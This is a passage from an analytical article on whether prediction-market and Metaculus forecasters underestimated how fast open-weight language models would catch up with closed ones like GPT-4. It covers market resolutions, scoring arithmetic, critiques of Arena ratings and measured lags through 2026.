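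The "Elon" market was also unresolved nine days after its deadline, according to the list that included MarlonK's market. FedorShabashev had told traders that "technically" it could resolve only on 31 December, so Command R+'s result in April could not end it early. Its terms relied on the last Arena update by 20 December, and the log of LMArena's *chatbot-arena-leaderboard* has one from 18 December. By then Nvidia's model and others were above the original GPT-4, so the right answer was YES on the natural reading of "any of them". If the phrase meant every version of GPT-4, the answer was NO, because no open model had caught up with GPT-4o.

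Kokotajlo's market probably turned on 405B as well. Metaculus's near-identical question resolved YES with 23 July as the date.

### The top open rating at the end of the year

Tetraspace avoided the question of parity by creating a market that would resolve to the highest Arena rating of any open model at the end of 2024, within a range of 1200 to 1700. On 16 December traders expected 1286, 17 points above Nemotron's rating in November.

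Part of the uncertainty was over Athene-V2, a model the startup Nexusflow licensed for personal use only. When a trader asked about it, Tetraspace responded on Manifold with the rule about legal downloads and publishable outputs. A personal-use license seems to satisfy this rule, though Tetraspace didn't name Athene-V2.

Ten days later, the release of DeepSeek-V3 meant the question no longer mattered. According to DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, its license forbids uses including military use, harm to minors and generating false information, but an ordinary person could download the model and post its output. It also reached the leaderboard in time. LMArena updated the leaderboard on 30 December and not again until 5 January, and on 31 December Willison found DeepSeek-V3 in seventh place, by far the highest of any openly licensed model. The final rating should therefore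 have been DeepSeek-V3's. The last stored copy of the market predates the model's release, so it doesn't include the number Tetraspace used.

### Was the Arena fair to open models?

In April 2025 Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of the ratings that two of these markets depended on. They found that the Arena showed closed models to voters more often than open ones and removed fewer of them. They estimated that, as a result, OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. A developer can use this data to train a model to give the kind of answers Arena voters like.

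"The Leaderboard Illusion" also found that some companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. If ten equally good versions each get a slightly wrong rating, the highest of the ten will usually be too high. The most extreme example, however, was Meta, a developer of open models, which tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

The Arena team disputed many of the paper's figures. It said it published a rating only for the version a company released, so a company couldn't pick its best score from testing to report. It also denied that developers who submitted fewer models for testing had been treated unfairly.

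If the critics are right that closed models had an advantage, the 97-point gap in late 2024 may overstate how far open models trailed GPT-4o in quality. The comparison with the original GPT-4 may instead favor open models. OpenAI finalized that version in March 2023, before LMSYS launched the Arena in May, so OpenAI cannot have trained it on Arena votes. Developers of the open models that passed it in 2024 had about a year to learn what those voters preferred.

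## Did forecasters underestimate how fast open models would catch up?

Forecasters probably didn't underestimate the speed by much. The best surviving evidence is the Metaculus question on whether a model at least as capable as the original GPT-4 would be available for download before 2025. Its forecasters gave this an average probability of about 73% over the ten months before it happened. They were worse at predicting when an open model would match the best models of the day. There were many Manifold parity markets, but they add limited evidence because nearly all the surviving prices date from after the models had reached parity or failed to.

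### The surviving prices

No 2023 price has been found for any of the seven parity markets, and no dated price at all for Kokotajlo's, mattt's or tk's. The table lists the dated prices that were found, the Metaculus average, and an eighth market known only by its title.

| Question | Probability | Date | Was the answer already known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model "as good as GPT4 by June 2024" | 12% | Unknown | Unclear |
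| FedorShabashev: Arena rating | 94% | 20 September 2024 | Mostly |
| JonEzeiza: second half of 2024 | 88% | 10 January 2025 | Yes |
| "Elon": AlpacaEval | 83% | 10 January 2025 | Yes |
| MarlonK: several benchmarks, consensus, public code | 76% | 10 January 2025 | Yes |
| Metaculus: as capable as the original GPT-4, before 2025 | about 73% on average | September 2023 to July 2024 | No |

By January 2025, anyone could look up how Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 had scored, so the three prices from that month are not forecasts, but they help in interpreting the others. If they had depended only on the models, they should have been close to 0% or 100%. They were 12 to 24 points away, mostly because traders didn't know whether or how anyone would settle the markets.

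Other markets had the same problem. In July 2025, half a year after its deadline, a Manifold market on whether China would make a model about as good as GPT-4 before 2025 stood at 89%. A market on whether an open model would be "equivalent" to GPT-4 by the end of 2025 stood at 82%, a year after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. A Manifold price between 80% and 90% could therefore mean that most traders thought the event had already happened.

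The 94% probability in FedorShabashev's market deserves only a little credit as a forecast. Command R+ had matched the original GPT-4 on the Arena five months earlier, so traders were mainly betting that the ratings would hold until December and that the creator would not require an open model to beat GPT-4o.

### One price, two verdicts

The 12% price may not be a clear case of underestimation, because the date of the last trade is unknown. Manifold listed the price in January 2025 and still listed it in a later copy, but trading had probably stopped around the June 2024 deadline.

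A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for YES and 0 for NO. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The 12% price gets one of two very different scores:

- If Llama 3 70B was as good as GPT-4: (0.12 − 1)² = 0.77
- If it was not: (0.12 − 0)² = 0.01

The market's title doesn't specify a test. Arena votes support the first answer, while MMLU scores support the second. Traders in JonEzeiza's market also leaned toward the second. In January 2025, they gave the first half of 2024 only a 2% chance.

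The missing date also makes the score harder to interpret. If traders set the price in 2023, they were predicting progress, but if they set it in June 2024, two months after Llama 3 70B came out, they were judging whether that model counted. In the second case, a score of 0.77 would mean that they had misjudged whether the model counted, and would be little evidence of whether they had underestimated open models.

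### What the Metaculus scores imply

The early probabilities on Metaculus' parity question are missing, but the site published a "baseline score" of 35.3 for the community's combined forecast, which is enough to work out a rough average.

At any one moment, the baseline score for a yes-or-no question is:

score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

Here p is the probability that forecasters gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecast of 50% scores 0, 80% scores 68, and certainty scores 100. The site averages these scores from the question's opening to its scheduled close.

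Early resolution complicates scoring. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* says that forecasters score zero for the time between an early resolution and the scheduled close. Otherwise people could game a question like this one, which can resolve YES at any time but NO only at the end. They could forecast nearly 100% at the start, when only YES is possible, and drop to a low number near the deadline.

The question was due to stay open for 460 days but resolved after 299, on the day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. The calculation therefore has two steps:

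- Average score while the question was live: 35.3 × 460 / 299 = 54.3
- Matching probability: 2^(54.3/100 − 1) = 0.73, or 73%

Ignoring the zeros would give 64%. The 73% is approximate. It is a geometric average, so low probabilities pull it down more than high ones pull it up, and it counts any time before the first forecast as a community forecast of 50%.

The forecast probably rose as the release of Llama 3.1 405B approached. If it was at 95% for the last 100 days, for example, it must have averaged about 64% before that. Even 64% would have been a fairly bold forecast in late 2023, when the best open models were only about as good as GPT-3.5.

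The 73% average and the 12% price are also compatible. Someone who believed both would have thought the second half of 2024 was by far the most likely time for parity, which is when Llama 3.1 405B came out. But the two numbers came from different people, and possibly from different months, so they aren't a single forecast.

Metaculus' looser question, on whether there would be an open-source model with GPT-4's capabilities before 2027, also resolved YES. Its baseline score of 22.0 looks poor, but a question that resolves long before its scheduled close gets zeros for the remaining time, which pull its average score toward zero. Converting the score into a probability would require the opening and resolution dates.

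### Too optimistic in 2023, too pessimistic in 2024

Forecasters were slightly too optimistic about open models on a shorter Metaculus question about the Arena's top five in September 2023. Metaculus gave the forecast a baseline score of 66.2, which needs no correction because the question ran to its scheduled end. The score implies that forecasters put an average of 21% on YES and 79% on NO, the correct answer.

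By contrast, forecasters slightly underestimated how fast GPT-4's rivals in general would catch up. NMorrison (2023), in *When will an LLM replace GPT-4 at the top*, asked when any model, open or closed, would take first place on the Arena from GPT-4. The community predicted 19 April 2024, but it happened 24 days earlier, on 26 March. The new leader must have been closed, since Command R+ was the top open model in April and ranked only sixth.

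The clearest evidence of underestimation comes from the Metaculus question *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023). On 27 December 2024, the probability for 1 January 2025, five days away, was 15%. The question resolved YES, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.72. The 18 forecasters on a linked Metaculus question gave the same event a 20% probability.

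Forecasters also doubted that open models would reach the frontier soon after that, putting the chance at 25% for the start of 2026 and 30% for the start of 2028.

The timing partly excuses the forecasters, because DeepSeek had released DeepSeek-V3 only the day before and many may not have updated their numbers. Some may also have expected a stricter reading of "frontier", because OpenAI already had o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. By October 2025 the forecast for 2026 had risen to 64%, but that part of the question was later annulled.

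### How much can one release prove?

These questions overlap heavily. At least four of the seven Manifold markets, and the Metaculus question with the 73% average, depended mainly on Llama 3.1 405B. If Meta had kept that model's weights private, several results would have depended on DeepSeek-V3, which came out only days before the deadline. The YES results in 2024 are therefore closer to one or two successes for open models than to half a dozen.

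The Manifold markets were also small. In January 2025 JonEzeiza's market had seven traders and Ṁ649 in total trading, less than a new user's starting balance. The market by tk had Ṁ1,035. FedorShabashev's had Ṁ8,503, but one confident person could still have moved its price.

### Betting on open models to win

Most forecasters did not expect open models to overtake closed ones, though they might have if they had overcorrected for being too pessimistic in 2024.

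In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted that open-source models would "soon become unbeatable". Manifold's *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?* let people bet on this, with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as judge. The market would resolve YES only if it was "decisively clear" by the end of 2025 that open models were more powerful or more cost-efficient. Either open models had to fill the leaderboards, with closed models far behind, or most business spending on running AI had to go to models built on open ones. If the answer was unclear, the market would resolve NO.

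The Manifold market was at 12% on 20 September 2024, with 301 traders. It resolved NO, so that forecast has a Brier score of 0.01. The market ended with 403 traders and Ṁ220,000 of trading, which makes it much better evidence than any of the parity markets.

In 2024, with a year and a half left before the deadline, one trader argued that "the gap is closed with 405b". Llama 3.1 405B had caught up with GPT-4, but OpenAI released a preview of o1 seven weeks later. After DeepSeek published R1, an open reasoning model, in January 2025, another trader made a better case for YES based on R1's low cost. Others replied that R1 was only sixth on the Arena and that the market's terms required a decisive lead. Those strict terms made NO the safer bet, so the result is weaker evidence of how close open models came.

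Manifold's *Will open-source AI win (through 2025)?*, a market from 2022, was meant to settle at a percentage based on open models' output, real-world use and prestige. Open models had about 30% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Manifold's moderators subtracted five points from that figure for lower prestige and settled the market at 25%.

A trader objected that OpenRouter handles very little of the closed companies' traffic. By the trader's figures, OpenRouter processed about 137 trillion tokens in all of 2025, and OpenAI's API processed as many in 16 days. The moderators considered 5%, then settled the market at its own trading price, 7%. The market therefore can't be used to grade forecasts, because the traders' price became the correct answer.

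Jacob Pfau chose a criterion that was easier to measure for Manifold's *EOY 2025* market. The best closed model had to lead the best open one by less than 50 points in the Arena's coding ratings at the end of 2025. The gap was 58 points in July 2024. A closed model should win about 58% of votes with a 58-point lead and about 57% with a 50-point lead, so open models needed only a tiny improvement relative to closed ones. Traders still gave this a 29% chance on 31 January 2025, but there were only eight of them. The final result is unknown.

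Forecasters were more optimistic about open models taking the Arena's top spot. In mid-September 2024, Metaculus' *Will a Llama model be ranked #1 overall* (2024) gave an 18% chance that one of Meta's models would lead at the end of the month, and none did.

### Measuring the lag

Instead of betting on whether open models will catch up, one can measure how long they take. Even for GPT-4, that time depends on the test. Command R+ matched it in Arena votes after 13 months, and Llama 3.1 405B passed it on most published tests after 16. DeepSeek-V3 was the first open base model known to beat GPT-4's MMLU score, and did so after 21 months.

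*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares later models. It divides the history of language models into three eras, uses different benchmarks for each and averages the results.

| Closed model | Open model that caught up | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | about 7.5 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-0528, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
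| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

They concluded that open models take about half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before. This pattern is based on three eras and depends on their choice of starting model in each. For the first era, they started with GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that no open model they tested caught up until Llama 3.1 405B. LMSYS had judged two open models close to GPT-3.5 on the Arena seven months before Llama 3.1 405B was released.

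*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 analysis, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It used WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that a model must solve by writing code. Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4 on these tasks more than a year after GPT-4's June 2023 version came out. Eleven months after OpenAI introduced o1, no open model had matched it on WeirdML, although one caught up with o1-preview in under nine months on Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks. The analysis calls its conclusions tentative because it had few models to compare.

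Much of the disagreement probably comes from using different tests. Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a well-known public benchmark, which is harder to do for an obscure one. They also report that Kimi K3, a newer open model, may beat Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 on their benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable for their own work.

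In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind closed ones. For the period since January 2026, it found an average lag of four months. The open models were about 8 points behind on its index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Individual scores are imprecise, however. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, but its uncertainty range of 148 to 159 includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

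Closed models also led on other measures in mid-2026. FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* reports that Fable 5 scored 60 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 51 for GLM-5.2, the best open model. On the Arena, Fable led the best clearly open-weight model by 36 points, enough to win about 55% of votes. The gap had been about 97 points in December 2024.

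### The market on a one-year lag

These measurements fit badly with Manifold's *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?*, which runs until 2030 and stood at 75% on 19 April 2026. One trader called the premise "demonstrably untrue", arguing that the lag had been eight months or less since mid-2023. That trader got eight months instead of 16 by comparing Llama 3.1 405B with GPT-4 Turbo, which came out eight months after the original GPT-4.

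Another trader replied that the true lag is longer because closed companies use their best models internally for months before release. Cloutier and colleagues estimated that Anthropic might have finished training Mythos, the model behind Fable, 114 days before it released Fable. Adding nearly four months to Epoch AI's average makes the lag about eight months, still well short of a year. That is probably too high, since open developers also take time to release their models after training them.

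The 75% is weak evidence that traders were underestimating open models in 2026 by more than forecasters had in 2023, because the market had only 16 traders and Ṁ765 of trading, and another market contradicts it. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Delay from the best "closed-source" model release* is about how far behind open models will be in 2027. On 9 May 2026, its two traders expected a lag of 9.3 months and gave only a 26% chance to a lag of more than a year.
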